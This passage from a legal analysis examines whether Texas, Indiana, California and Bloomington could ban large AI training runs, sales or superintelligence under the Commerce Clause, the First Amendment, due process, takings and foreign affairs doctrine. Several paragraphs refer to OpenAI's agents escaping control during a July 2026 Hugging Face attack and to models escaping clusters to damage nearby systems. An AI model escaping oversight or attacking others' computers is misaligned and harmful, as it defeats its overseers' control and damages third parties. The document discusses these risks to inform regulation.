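Texas's training ban would not discriminate, because it would apply equally to developers from Austin and San Francisco. It would discriminate if Texas exempted companies headquartered there, or allowed large training runs only for models that would serve Texans.

A state ban would burden interstate commerce, but probably not substantially. Customers everywhere could still buy large models, and developers could train them in other states. If Texas passed a ban, moving might be expensive for a company that had just built a cluster there, but that cost would fall on one company, not on the interstate market as a whole. The company might reply that the ban does nothing for safety if developers can escape it by moving to Oklahoma. This argument partly defeats itself, because if moving is that easy, the ban can hardly be a heavy burden on interstate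 commerce. Texas could also point to local benefits that don't depend on what Oklahoma does, such as a lower risk that an experimental model escapes from a cluster in Texas and damages nearby systems.

The training ban is easiest to defend against the objection that it regulates conduct outside the state. Texas would be regulating machines inside Texas, and the ban would apply whether or not anyone ever sold the model. Even Justice Brett Kavanaugh, the sharpest critic of California's pork law, wrote that each state may regulate "farming, manufacturing, and production practices in that State" as it sees fit, according to his opinion on FindLaw. A training ban regulates a production practice. It would affect AI users in other states, just as forbidding a mine or a chemical plant affects out-of-state customers.

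Texas might want to count operations performed in other states, to stop a developer from splitting a run between two clusters. That would be riskier, but Texas could probably defend it if the penalty applied only to the part of the run that took place in Texas.

### Applying the tests to the sales ban

Indiana's sales ban closely resembles the pork law. Each forbids selling a product in the state because of how it was made, regardless of where, and each lets producers sell the same product elsewhere. Indiana's ban also wouldn't discriminate on its face. If no developer in Indiana trains models this large, the entire direct burden would fall on out-of-state companies, but that was also true in *Exxon*. The law would be at serious risk of being struck down if Indiana exempted models trained in its own data centers, because it would then be steering business into the state, as Arizona did with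 cantaloupes.

The developer could shrink all its models, offer a smaller one in Indiana or leave the state, and Gorsuch's group described the same kinds of choices for pork farmers. Leaving Indiana would be much easier than leaving California, which Kavanaugh said accounts for 13 percent of the country's pork consumption. If California adopted the same ban, developers might change the models they train for all their customers, and the four dissenters in *Ross* would probably find a substantial burden on interstate commerce.

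Both sides invoke the equality of the states. Frazier argues that California shouldn't steer national policy just because its market is large. Gorsuch wrote in *Ross* that judging a law by the size of the state's market would give voters in small states more power than voters in large states to regulate sales within their own borders. His argument seems stronger as a reading of the Constitution, though the effect on other states remains the same.

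After *Ross*, an extraterritoriality challenge is unlikely to defeat the sales ban if Indiana regulates only sales in Indiana. The example's wording is slightly too broad, because it forbids offers to Indiana's "residents" even when they are in another state. In *Midwest Title Loans v. Mills* (2010), the Seventh Circuit, which covers Indiana, held that the state couldn't apply its lending law to loans that Indiana residents took out at an Illinois lender's offices in Illinois. A ban on offers made to people while they are in Indiana would avoid this problem.

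Indiana should also be careful about sales through intermediaries. If a California developer licenses its model to a cloud company in Washington State, and that company sells access to a Bloomington hospital, Indiana can safely penalize the sale to the hospital. Penalizing the license to the cloud company would invite a comparison with the Minnesota drug law.

Indiana would face a similar difficulty if it tried to supervise how developers work elsewhere. In *Legato Vapors v. Cook* (2017), the Seventh Circuit stopped Indiana from applying detailed rules on factory equipment and security to out-of-state makers of vaping liquid. *Ross* may have weakened that decision, since California's pork rule also depended on conditions at out-of-state farms. But California only banned sales within the state and did not try to run the farms. Indiana would have a stronger case for asking a developer to certify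 a model's size than for requiring it to install particular locks at a cluster in Texas.

### Rules that follow a company across state lines

California might forbid companies with offices in the state from directing a large training run anywhere in the country. This would be more effective than Texas's ban, because a developer couldn't avoid it by renting another cluster, but it would also be more vulnerable in court. In *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christie's* (2015), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that gave artists a royalty when their work was resold. It struck down the part that applied to sales in other states merely because the seller lived in California.

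A frontier developer has a closer connection to California than that. Its researchers may design, start and monitor the run from San Francisco, so California could argue it was regulating work done inside the state. *Ross* supports this argument, because Gorsuch described *MITE* there as a case about people with no connection to Illinois. The developer would answer that the computing happens in Texas, where it is legal. The same dispute could arise in the California nuisance suits if a judge ordered OpenAI or its competitors to stop training everywhere. If a company launched agents from California that damaged other people's computers, an order against those agents would be easier to defend than an order against all large runs.

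Cities are subject to the dormant Commerce Clause too. In *Dean Milk v. Madison* (1951), the Supreme Court struck down a Wisconsin city's rule that milk sold there as pasteurized must come from a plant within five miles of its central square. Bloomington's ban favors no local company, so it shouldn't fail for discrimination. Its most doubtful part would again be the reported clause on outsiders who contribute to an AI agent's local activity. A programmer in Oregon who wrote one component of such an agent might have no other connection to Indiana, which would make the case much more like *MITE* than the pork case.

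## Is building or releasing an AI model protected speech?

The First Amendment probably protects releasing an AI model in some circumstances, but training one has a weaker claim to protection. Even if a state such as Texas has full power to ban training, Congress has not legislated on the subject, and the ban hardly burdens interstate commerce, a court would still have to strike the ban down if it violated a developer's freedom of speech. Congress couldn't make the ban valid by authorizing it, as it can when a state law burdens interstate commerce, because the First Amendment binds Congress as well as states and cities.

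### How courts test a law that affects speech

How closely a judge examines a law depends mostly on whether it regulates speech or conduct and, if it regulates speech, whether it singles out a subject or message.

| Test | When it applies | What the government must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | The law regulates conduct that expresses nothing | A reasonable link to a legitimate purpose | The law survives |
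| *Zauderer* review, after a 1985 case | The law makes a business disclose plain facts | The facts are uncontroversial, and disclosure serves a substantial interest without undue burden | The law usually survives |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The law affects speech without regard to its message, or restricts commercial speech | An important interest, and a rule that doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary | Hard to predict |
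| Strict scrutiny | The law singles out speech for its subject or message | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule | The law usually falls |

In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card to protest the Vietnam War. It applied what became intermediate scrutiny and reasoned that the government needed people to keep their cards, whatever they meant by burning them. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), a local prosecutor in New York had sued to close a bookstore because customers were using it for prostitution. The Court applied no speech test because it treated the proposed closure as a response to conduct, even though closing the store would also have stopped the sale of books. New York's highest court later barred the closure under the state's constitution.

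### What courts have said about computer code

Code conveys ideas to people who can read it and also makes machines do things. Around 2000, three federal appeals courts considered how the First Amendment applies to code.

- In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a professor wanted to publish an encryption program without the license that federal export rules required. A Ninth Circuit panel held that his source code, the human-readable text of the program, was expressive because cryptographers used such code to state ideas precisely and check one another's work. The court later withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never took place, so it binds nobody.
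- In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit protected source code generally, comparing it to a musical score that only trained people can read. It called for intermediate scrutiny but left a lower court to apply it.
- In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the defendant had posted a program that unlocked DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that programmers can speak to one another in code, even in the machine-readable kind. It upheld the federal ban anyway, because Congress had targeted what the program could do.

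The Third Circuit reexamined all three cases in February 2026. New Jersey had made it a crime to give unlicensed residents files for 3D-printing guns, and a company called Defense Distributed sued. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Krause (2026) wrote for the court that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code. Judges must consider what kind of code it is, who is communicating with whom, and for what purpose. The company lost because its complaint didn't explain what its files expressed.

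Krause rejected the comparison with a musical score because writing a score doesn't create something that can perform a task. A player-piano roll is arguably a counterexample, though its task is to play music. She found a closer parallel in aeronautical charts, which courts have treated as products, like a compass, even though they convey information.

Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation (2026) have petitioned the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more". New Jersey at first declined to respond, but the Court requested a response and the state filed one on November 25, according to the docket in *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026). The justices had not yet said whether they would take the case.

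These decisions leave two large gaps for AI. Model weights are not ordinary source code, and no engineer wrote them line by line. The cases also concern sharing code, whereas a training ban would stop a developer from running it.

### The argument that a compute threshold regulates conduct

Texas would defend its training ban by pointing out that the limit is based on the number of arithmetic operations. An inspector could check compliance without reading any of the training data or the model's answers, and the limit would apply equally to a weather model and a chatbot. A developer could still publish its methods, argue for any position, and train models with any political outlook below 10^27 operations. *Corley* also supports the state, because the Second Circuit said there that a programmer's instructions to a computer are never protected speech, and training consists largely of such instructions.

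Texas could also cite *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). Congress had barred American companies from distributing or hosting TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, gave up control. The Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. It upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny because the government was trying to keep China from collecting data on about 170 million American users, regardless of what those users posted.

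The Court acknowledged in *TikTok* that it had no clear framework for laws that restrict nonexpressive activity but mostly burden people who are expressing themselves. Developers would say the training ban is such a law. If Congress could threaten to close a platform where so many people spoke, a limit on computing should have a good chance of surviving the same test. But the justices gave weight to the federal government's judgment about a foreign adversary, and Texas couldn't count on the same deference.

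### The argument that it suppresses expression and inquiry

Developers would answer that a government can suppress speech by restricting what speakers need to produce it. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a state tax on the paper and ink that publishers used. The Court objected that the tax applied only to the press and that, because the first $100,000 of paper and ink each year was exempt, only a few large publishers paid it. The tax was unconstitutional even though it didn't depend on what newspapers printed and nobody had shown that legislators meant to punish them. Restricting AI development above a threshold of 10^27 operations would also affect only a handful of companies, most of which make products that generate language.

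Developers would also argue that making something expressive deserves the same protection as distributing it. In *Anderson v. City of Hermosa Beach* (2010), the Ninth Circuit relied on that principle to strike down a California city's ban on tattoo parlors. Developers choose the text a model learns from and train it toward a particular tone and set of values, so they could describe training as a series of editorial decisions.

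*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) gives that description some support. Florida and Texas had limited how large social media platforms could remove or rank posts. The Supreme Court said that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards. It sent both cases back without finally deciding whether either law was valid, because the lower courts hadn't examined the full range of the laws' applications. The Court also left open how to treat feeds that respond only to users' behavior. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote separately that an AI tool's choices might be too far removed from any person's choices to count as that person's expression.

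Lower courts have not extended *Moody* to every algorithm. In *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. Bonta*, Davila (2026) refused in August to block California's restrictions on personalized feeds for minors. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) objected that the judge protected a platform's choice to block speech but not its choice to recommend it.

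The developers' remaining argument is that a cap blocks scientific inquiry, because nobody can be sure what a larger model will do until someone trains one. This is a serious policy objection, but the Supreme Court has never recognized a general right to conduct experiments. Governments already restrict research with dangerous pathogens and radioactive material, even when the results would be worth publishing.

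Texas seems to have the better argument as long as its ban covers every kind of large training run. If it covered only models that generate text, it would look much more like the Minnesota tax. The legislature's reasons would matter too. It would help the state's case if a sponsor talked about models breaking into computers, but developers could argue for strict scrutiny if a sponsor talked about models spreading propaganda.

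### Publishing a model's weights

*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that weights mainly instruct machines, while people use source code to express ideas to each other. This is accurate for a company that downloads a model to run its customer service, but less accurate for researchers, who examine weights to learn how a model works, modify them, and need the same file to check one another's findings. The Ninth Circuit found source code expressive in *Bernstein* partly because cryptographers used it this way.

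Under Krause's approach, the answer could depend on who posts the weights and why. A university laboratory that releases a model with a paper about its internal workings has a much better claim to protection than a company that releases one to win customers. Even in the laboratory's case, a court might apply only intermediate scrutiny if the state showed, as the government did in *Corley*, that it was concerned with what the file can do.

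If model weights count as speech, a state that required a license to publish them would have an additional problem. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which require speakers to get permission first, because officials may refuse or delay permission to suppress views they dislike. A fixed rule with penalties after publication would avoid that objection, but it might forbid releases that a licensing agency would have allowed.

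### A model's answers and the people who read them

Only one court has considered at any length whether a chatbot's answers are speech, and it left the question open. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a role-playing chatbot app, alleging that one of its characters caused her 14-year-old son to kill himself. The company compared its characters to those in video games, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). The comparison mattered because the Supreme Court had held in 2011 that video games are protected speech.

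The mother argued that words are speech only if a human means to communicate something with them. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* reports that she relied on a decision in which a federal appeals court doubted that a talking cat named Blackie had free speech rights.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway said she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", according to Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment site. She let the suit proceed but ruled that the company could assert its users' right to receive what the chatbot wrote. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, so no appeals court will review her order, and other judges don't have to follow it. OpenAI is now making a First Amendment defense in a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, according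 to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) called Conway's reluctance unfortunate, since chatbots communicate in words. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that AI output is speech and that treating it as anything else would be worse, because the government could then decide what answers people may get. At a September panel held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Megan Iorio of the privacy group EPIC said that some of a developer's choices are expressive, but rejected both the view that everything is speech and the view that nothing is. Her view fits the cases best. A company makes an expressive choice when it trains its chatbot to avoid insulting religious believers, but it may not be making one when its agent deletes a customer's files.

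The users' right may matter more in a challenge to a ban. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist publications by mail from abroad, without deciding whether the foreign senders had any rights. People in Indiana could make a similar claim against a sales ban even if no court treated a model as a speaker. Indiana would answer that residents could still use smaller models, search engines and libraries.

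### Making developers disclose information

California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train any generative AI system that the public in California can use. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources of the data and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. xAI sued on December 29, 2025. It claimed that the law compels speech, is vague and takes trade secrets, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*.

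Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on March 4, 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints much of his order. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help customers compare models. He applied intermediate scrutiny rather than the easier *Zauderer* test, and concluded that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning but not that it was likely to. xAI asked the Ninth Circuit on November 18 to reverse him. That court had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

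The appeal could affect other AI laws, including SB 53, California's safety disclosure law for frontier developers. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit has applied strict scrutiny to some laws that make companies report opinions on contested subjects. One required social media companies to report how they handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation, and the court ruled against it in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (Smith, 2024). Another required online services to assess the risks their products posed to children. The paper advises legislators to ask for facts and to avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a dispute.

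By that standard, SB 53's requirement to report safety incidents looks fairly safe. Its requirement that large developers publish assessments of catastrophic risk is more vulnerable to challenge, since experts disagree sharply about that risk. California's best defense is that developers write their own frameworks and may say that they consider the danger small. A mild disclosure law could face a more serious speech challenge than a cap on training, because a published report is clearly speech, while a training run may not be. A state could reduce this legal risk by having developers report confidentially to an agency.

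### Applying the tests to two bans

If a court treated the training ban as a rule about conduct, Texas would need only a rational reason and would almost certainly win. Under intermediate scrutiny, Texas would have to show that the danger was real and that the ban didn't restrict much more speech than necessary. OpenAI's loss of control over its agents during the Hugging Face attack is good evidence of danger, but weaker evidence for a limit at 10^27, because it doesn't show that models above that limit are the ones that escape.

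Developers would also propose milder rules, such as mandatory containment or outside testing. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Supreme Court struck down Massachusetts's 35-foot buffer zones around abortion clinics because the state hadn't seriously tried narrower measures. Texas could reply that California's disclosure law was already in force when OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026. But disclosure is among the weakest alternatives, and its failure wouldn't prove that strict containment rules would also fail. The ban would probably survive intermediate scrutiny if Texas built a careful record, but its chances would be poor if legislators picked a number without evidence to support it.

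A law based on a compute threshold would probably fail strict scrutiny. Preventing mass deaths is clearly a compelling interest, but the threshold is only a rough proxy for danger, so a judge would find it hard to accept the law as narrowly tailored.

The city ban is closer to a restriction on speech, because it forbids deployment, the stage at which people receive a model's answers. In *City of Ladue v. Gilleo* (1994), the Supreme Court struck down a Missouri city's ban on most signs at homes because it closed off an important way of communicating, even though the city wasn't trying to suppress any message. A ban on deploying advanced AI might do the same by cutting people off from a very capable source of information. The city would also struggle to show that its ban protected anyone from a system running elsewhere.

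For now, though, such a case would be hard to win. If no superintelligent system exists, the ban hasn't silenced anyone. *Moody* also makes it hard to strike down a whole law before officials apply it, because the challenger must compare the law's unconstitutional applications with its valid ones. Many valid applications would not involve speech, such as banning a system that controls a hospital's equipment or trades electricity. A chatbot company would have a stronger case if Bloomington later tried to stop its chatbot from answering people's questions.

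### Is "superintelligence" too vague?

Due process requires a law to give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids and officials some standard for enforcing it. In *Coates v. Cincinnati* (1971), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that made it a crime for three or more people to gather on a sidewalk and be "annoying" to passersby, because nobody could know in advance whose annoyance counted.

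A law isn't vague just because a violation is hard to prove. In the gun-printing case, Krause relied on the Supreme Court's explanation that a law is vague when it leaves unclear what must be proved ("the indeterminacy of precisely what that fact is"). She upheld a ban on files that "may be used" to program a printer to make a gun, because an expert can determine whether a file can be used that way.

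A limit of 10^27 operations should pass easily. The legislature would have to say whether the count includes failed runs, later fine-tuning, and computing that another model used to produce training data. Once it did, the remaining disputes would be about evidence.

The city ban is much more vulnerable to a vagueness challenge. Bloomington's definition names neither the tasks nor the margin, so two experts with identical test results could disagree about whether a company broke the law. *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) would help the city somewhat. The Court allowed more imprecision in business regulations with civil penalties, partly because companies can ask officials what a rule means, but courts are stricter when a vague law also threatens speech. A list of tests with passing scores would fix most of the problem. Bernal similarly rejected xAI's vagueness claim because the unclear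 phrase "high-level summary" came with a list of what to include.

### Does a ban take property?

The Fifth Amendment requires governments to pay for private property they take. A developer with a new cluster in Texas might say that the training ban destroyed its investment. Courts have long rejected most claims of this kind. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court let Kansas ban the manufacture of alcohol without paying a brewer whose buildings had lost most of their value.

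Under *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), modern courts usually weigh the owner's loss, its reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action. The Texas developer could still use its chips for smaller models or rent them out, so its loss would be far from total. It would also have trouble arguing that it didn't expect the restriction, given years of public debate about limiting AI. Its claim would be stronger if Texas had recruited the data center with promises about how it could be used, and much stronger if the state seized the chips or the weights.

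The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can also be property, so forcing a company to disclose them can be a taking. xAI made this argument against AB 2013, but Bernal faulted it for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). A ban on training or sales wouldn't require a developer to reveal anything. Even if a takings claim succeeded, a court would normally award compensation rather than block the law, so Texas could keep its ban if it was willing to pay.

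## Do national security and foreign affairs shut the states out?

A state ban on training or selling very large AI models would probably survive the objection that AI is a national security matter. The ban would be legally vulnerable if the state applied it to the federal government's own work or used it to influence another country. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and maintain armed forces, and it leaves most diplomacy to the president. But state laws on ports, power plants and taxes also affect the country's strength, and states may still pass them.

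The case for exclusive federal control usually rests on competition with China. In March 2025 OpenAI warned the government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Abiri (2025), quotes this warning as typical of the industry. It argues that giving up safety rules for speed is a bad trade because AI capabilities spread too quickly for any country to keep a lead. It notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months.

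A court would ask whether the state was interfering with a foreign policy the federal government had actually adopted, or perhaps whether the state was conducting a foreign policy of its own. It wouldn't decide who is right about the AI race. Lawyers call the doctrine foreign affairs preemption, and most of the law comes from three Supreme Court cases.

### Three states that lost

*Zschernig v. Miller* (1968) involved an Oregon resident whose heirs lived in East Germany. Oregon let foreigners inherit only if their country gave Americans the same right and wouldn't confiscate the money. The Court struck the law down because it led state judges to pass judgment on communist governments, even though the Justice Department had told the Court that the law did not unduly interfere with diplomacy.

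Massachusetts lost on narrower grounds. In 1996 it barred its agencies from buying from companies that did business with Burma, unless competing bids were more than 10 percent higher or another exception applied. Three months later Congress passed its own sanctions, which the president could tighten, waive or lift. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), unanimously held that the federal statute preempted the state's boycott. The boycott had no end date and covered business that Congress had chosen to allow, so the president had less to offer Burma in return for reform. It was preempted even though Massachusetts and Congress both wanted to improve human rights there. *Foreign Affairs Federalism and Well-Meaning Mischief* (2000), from the foreign policy think tank FPRI, criticized this reasoning for leaving states free to pursue foreign policies wherever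 Congress hadn't acted.

In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that no federal statute prohibited. To help Holocaust survivors collect on unpaid policies, the state had ordered insurers to disclose every policy that they or related companies sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, or lose their licenses. President Bill Clinton had negotiated a fund of 10 billion German marks for victims of German companies, with insurers settling claims voluntarily through an international commission. His deputy treasury secretary wrote to California that its law was damaging that effort. The Court ruled against California by 5 to 4, saying the state was using "an iron fist where the President has consistently chosen kid gloves", according to the opinion on FindLaw.

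Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented in *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) because no executive agreement or other formal statement of policy disapproved of laws like California's Holocaust disclosure law (ThinkAdvisor, *Supreme Court Rejects Calif. Holocaust Disclosure Law*, 2003). Denning and Ramsey wrote that the decision "owes essentially nothing to prior cases or practice" (*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi and Executive Preemption in Foreign Affairs*, 2004). The Court seemed to retreat in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), where it said its cases on executive agreements that settle claims involved a narrow set of circumstances.

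So it is unsettled whether courts can strike down a state law for intruding on foreign affairs when no federal policy opposes it. The Supreme Court struck down an Oregon law this way in 1968, but it hasn't since then struck down a state law on that basis alone, and in *Garamendi* it declined to say whether the approach was still correct. Some lower courts still use it. In *Movsesian v. Victoria Versicherung* (2012), the Ninth Circuit struck down a California law on insurance claims by victims of the Armenian genocide. It required no conflicting federal policy, because the state's real purpose was to take a position on a foreign affairs question.

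### Is wanting to beat China a policy?

A general wish to stay ahead of China is probably not enough to preempt a training ban. Clinton's policy on insurance claims was specific. He had signed agreements with named countries, and his officials had told California exactly how its law interfered with that policy. President Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws aims to sustain American dominance, but that goal doesn't determine how large a model a company may train in Texas. If it did, it could also override a state's corporate taxes or its limits on power plants, since those slow AI companies too.

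In *United States v. California* (2020), federal judge William Shubb rejected a similar argument about climate policy. The Trump administration had sued California in 2019 for linking its carbon market with Quebec's, arguing that the link undermined the president's decision to leave the Paris climate agreement and seek a better deal. Shubb found no clear federal policy that the program contradicted.

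According to Dille, the Justice Department's November task force is the department's main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force. A task force can recommend or carry out a policy, but the existence of a new federal office doesn't prohibit states from doing anything.

Other federal actions would count for much more.

- Congress could pass a law like the FRONTIER Act, which would let a federal official suspend AI development. *Crosby* would then help a developer challenge a permanent state ban, even one that served the same safety goal.
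- The president could order a company to train a particular model under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government put its own orders first. The act protects companies from penalties for obeying such an order, so Texas very likely couldn't punish the developer.
- The United States could sign an agreement with China. If both countries promised to train nothing above 10^28 operations, Texas could probably keep its lower limit of 10^27, because neither would have promised to train models that large. Texas could not refuse to admit inspectors whom the agreement entitled to visit its clusters.

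A state can also create a foreign affairs problem by how it writes its law. If a Texas training ban ended when China adopted a matching limit, Texas officials would have to judge China's conduct, as Oregon's courts judged East Germany's. A sales ban on only Chinese models would be riskier than the example Indiana ban, which applies no matter who built the model.

### Regulating the federal government itself

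Under a separate limit, intergovernmental immunity, a state may not regulate the federal government directly or discriminate against it or its contractors. Two California cities, Arcata and Eureka, violated the ban on direct regulation in 2008 with ordinances that fined military recruiters who approached minors. Courthouse News reported that Judge Saundra Brown Armstrong struck down both ordinances, partly because they placed federal conduct under local control.

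*United States v. Washington* (2022) shows how strict the ban on discrimination is. The case concerned Hanford, a site in Washington State that once made plutonium for nuclear weapons. Workers for federal contractors were cleaning up the waste there, and in 2018 the state made it easier for them to get compensation by presuming that their jobs had caused certain illnesses. The law covered almost nobody else. Although the dangers at Hanford were real, the Supreme Court unanimously struck the law down because it singled out federal contractors for costs that other employers didn't bear. Congress had let states apply their general compensation laws on federal land, but it hadn't clearly allowed a special rule for the government's contractors.

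Texas's training ban would break this rule if it exempted state universities but not federal laboratories doing similar work. Texas could not enforce even a neutral ban against the Energy Department for training a model on its own computers at Pantex, the nuclear weapons plant near Amarillo.

### Oakland's nuclear-free zone

Oakland, California, lost the best-known case about a local ban on a technology with military uses. On November 8, 1988, 57 percent of its voters approved Measure T, which Nevins describes in *The Constitutionality of Oakland's Nuclear Free Zone Ordinance*. The measure banned nuclear reactors, the production of nuclear weapons and their components, and the storage or reprocessing of hazardous radioactive material. Anyone moving such material through the city had to give notice first. The city could not invest in nuclear weapons makers or, with some exceptions, buy from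 them. After two years, nobody could knowingly do nuclear weapons work in Oakland, including classified research. The measure applied to government agencies as well as companies, with no exemption for federal ones.

Oakland could cause the military more trouble than most cities could. It contained a naval depot that stocked spare parts for nuclear weapons and an Energy Department office that oversaw weapons design, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Oakland Set for Showdown With Washington Over Nuclear-Free Zone*. Five nuclear-powered ships were based next door in Alameda. In May 1989, the city told the federal government that it would try to enforce its nuclear-free zone measure. The Justice Department sued on September 6. It warned that the measure could force some federal installations to leave, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1989).

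Judge John Vukasin ruled for the government on August 23, 1990, without a trial. He accepted that the measure would interfere with national security only slightly. But he held that it was so broad that it "cannot help but conflict" with federal authority, and that both its purpose and its effect were to interfere with national defense. He also held that federal statutes on atomic energy and hazardous materials transport preempted parts of it. Only two minor provisions survived, one on the city's investments in Treasury securities and one requiring signs at the city limits. Nevins criticized Vukasin for not asking whether Oakland had other legitimate reasons for its rules, such as the economic ones that had saved California's moratorium on new reactors.

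Oakland chose not to appeal. Its council reaffirmed the measure in 1992 as far as the law allowed, according to Oakland Wiki's *Measure T*. The measure still had some effect in 2013, when a contractor the city had picked for a surveillance center turned out to be violating it.

About 164 American communities had declared themselves nuclear-free by 1989, and the federal government had challenged none of the others. Most had nothing nuclear to ban. Malibu's declaration came from its honorary mayor, the actor Martin Sheen. About 15 places restricted city business with weapons companies, and Takoma Park, Maryland, phased out police cars made by General Motors, a large defense contractor. Chicago banned weapons work in 1986 but exempted the federal government. Nevins reported that a survey of more than 300 local firms with federal business found none that did weapons work.

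Bloomington's ban on superintelligence resembles Chicago's ordinance more than Oakland's, since no system the ban covers exists yet. But its supporters have created a risk by describing it as a way to make higher levels of government act. Vukasin distinguished Oakland's measure from an ordinary safety rule partly because Oakland wanted to "encourage change" in federal nuclear policy. Bloomington's best answer is that the federal government had a detailed nuclear weapons policy in 1990 but has no comparable policy on superintelligence. The city would still be safer if it exempted federal work, especially since the Navy runs a large weapons engineering center at Crane, about 25 miles away.

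### Developers with defense contracts

A defense contract doesn't free a company from state law. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. If such contracts made companies immune, almost no state could regulate a leading developer.

The most useful precedent is the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Arthur D. Little, Inc. vs. Commissioner of Health and Hospitals of Cambridge* (1985). Arthur D. Little, a consulting firm, was testing small amounts of chemical warfare agents for the Defense Department at a laboratory a few hundred feet from homes. In 1984 the city's health commissioner banned the testing and storage of five such agents anywhere in Cambridge. The company could not both obey the ban and perform its contract, but the court upheld the ban because a contract with the government isn't federal law. If it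 were, the department could exempt any firm from local safety rules by hiring it.

Arthur D. Little also warned that other cities would copy Cambridge until there was nowhere left to do the research. The court called this too hypothetical, since only one other city had considered the issue and the military could use its own bases. The argument might be more persuasive for AI. Few places have a cluster large enough for a training run of 10^27 operations, and if Texas had the only one available, banning the run there could delay a defense project by years.

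Federal courts don't have to follow the Massachusetts court, and some have protected contractors more. In *GEO Group v. Newsom* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that California probably couldn't ban private immigration detention centers, because the federal government relied on them for nearly all its detention in the state. Yet in 2025 the same court let Washington State require a private detention company to pay detainee workers the minimum wage. A state seems to have more freedom to raise a contractor's costs than to prevent it from doing the work.

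| Who trains the model in Texas | Could Texas enforce its training ban? |
|---|---|
| A federal agency, on its own computers | No, unless Congress consents |
| A company, in a run that its federal contract requires | Unclear; less likely if no other site could do the work |
| A company that later sells the finished model to the Pentagon | Probably yes |
| A federal contractor, under a ban that covers only federal contractors | No |

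An exemption for federal work would fix most of these defects. Texas could exempt federal agencies and any training run that a federal contract specifically requires. Treating the federal government better than private companies is not discrimination against it. The exemption would not make a ban written to influence China lawful. It would also leave a gap in safety, because a model trained for the Navy could escape as easily as one trained for hospitals. And a developer could use one small federal contract to justify training its main commercial model, which would defeat the ban. Texas could prevent that by limiting the exemption to models that the developer supplies only to the government.

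### Agreements with other states and countries

States could make their bans harder to avoid by acting together. The Constitution requires Congress's consent for any "Agreement or Compact with another State, or with a foreign Power". But since *Virginia v. Tennessee* (1893), the Supreme Court has read this to cover only agreements that increase the states' power at the federal government's expense. In *U.S. Steel v. Multistate Tax Commission* (1978), it upheld a tax compact that Congress had never approved, because each member could have done the same things alone, kept control of its own tax rules, and was free to leave at any time.

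Ten states could therefore probably pass identical training bans and share what their inspectors found. Each state could also write its ban to take effect only after the other nine had passed theirs, so that none would lose its data centers to a neighbor. In *Northeast Bancorp v. Federal Reserve* (1985), the Court doubted that matching banking laws in Massachusetts and Connecticut amounted to a compact. The states would be much more likely to need Congress's consent if they created a commission that could set the threshold for all of them or promised not to withdraw.

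Congress's consent can turn a compact between states into federal law and protect it from a dormant Commerce Clause challenge, even where the Constitution doesn't require consent. In the 1980s, Congress approved regional compacts that let states refuse low-level radioactive waste from outside their region. But a Congress willing to approve a ten-state ban on large training runs might prefer to pass a national one.

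The Constitution forbids states to make treaties with foreign governments, even if Congress agrees, but states often make less formal arrangements with them. Judge Shubb held that California's arrangement with Quebec was neither a treaty nor a compact that needed Congress's consent, partly because either side could leave. California could probably sign a nonbinding memorandum with Britain to exchange the results of safety tests. A binding promise to China to cap training runs would need at least Congress's consent, and a court might well call it a treaty.

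## Can states and cities limit AI through land, power and permits?

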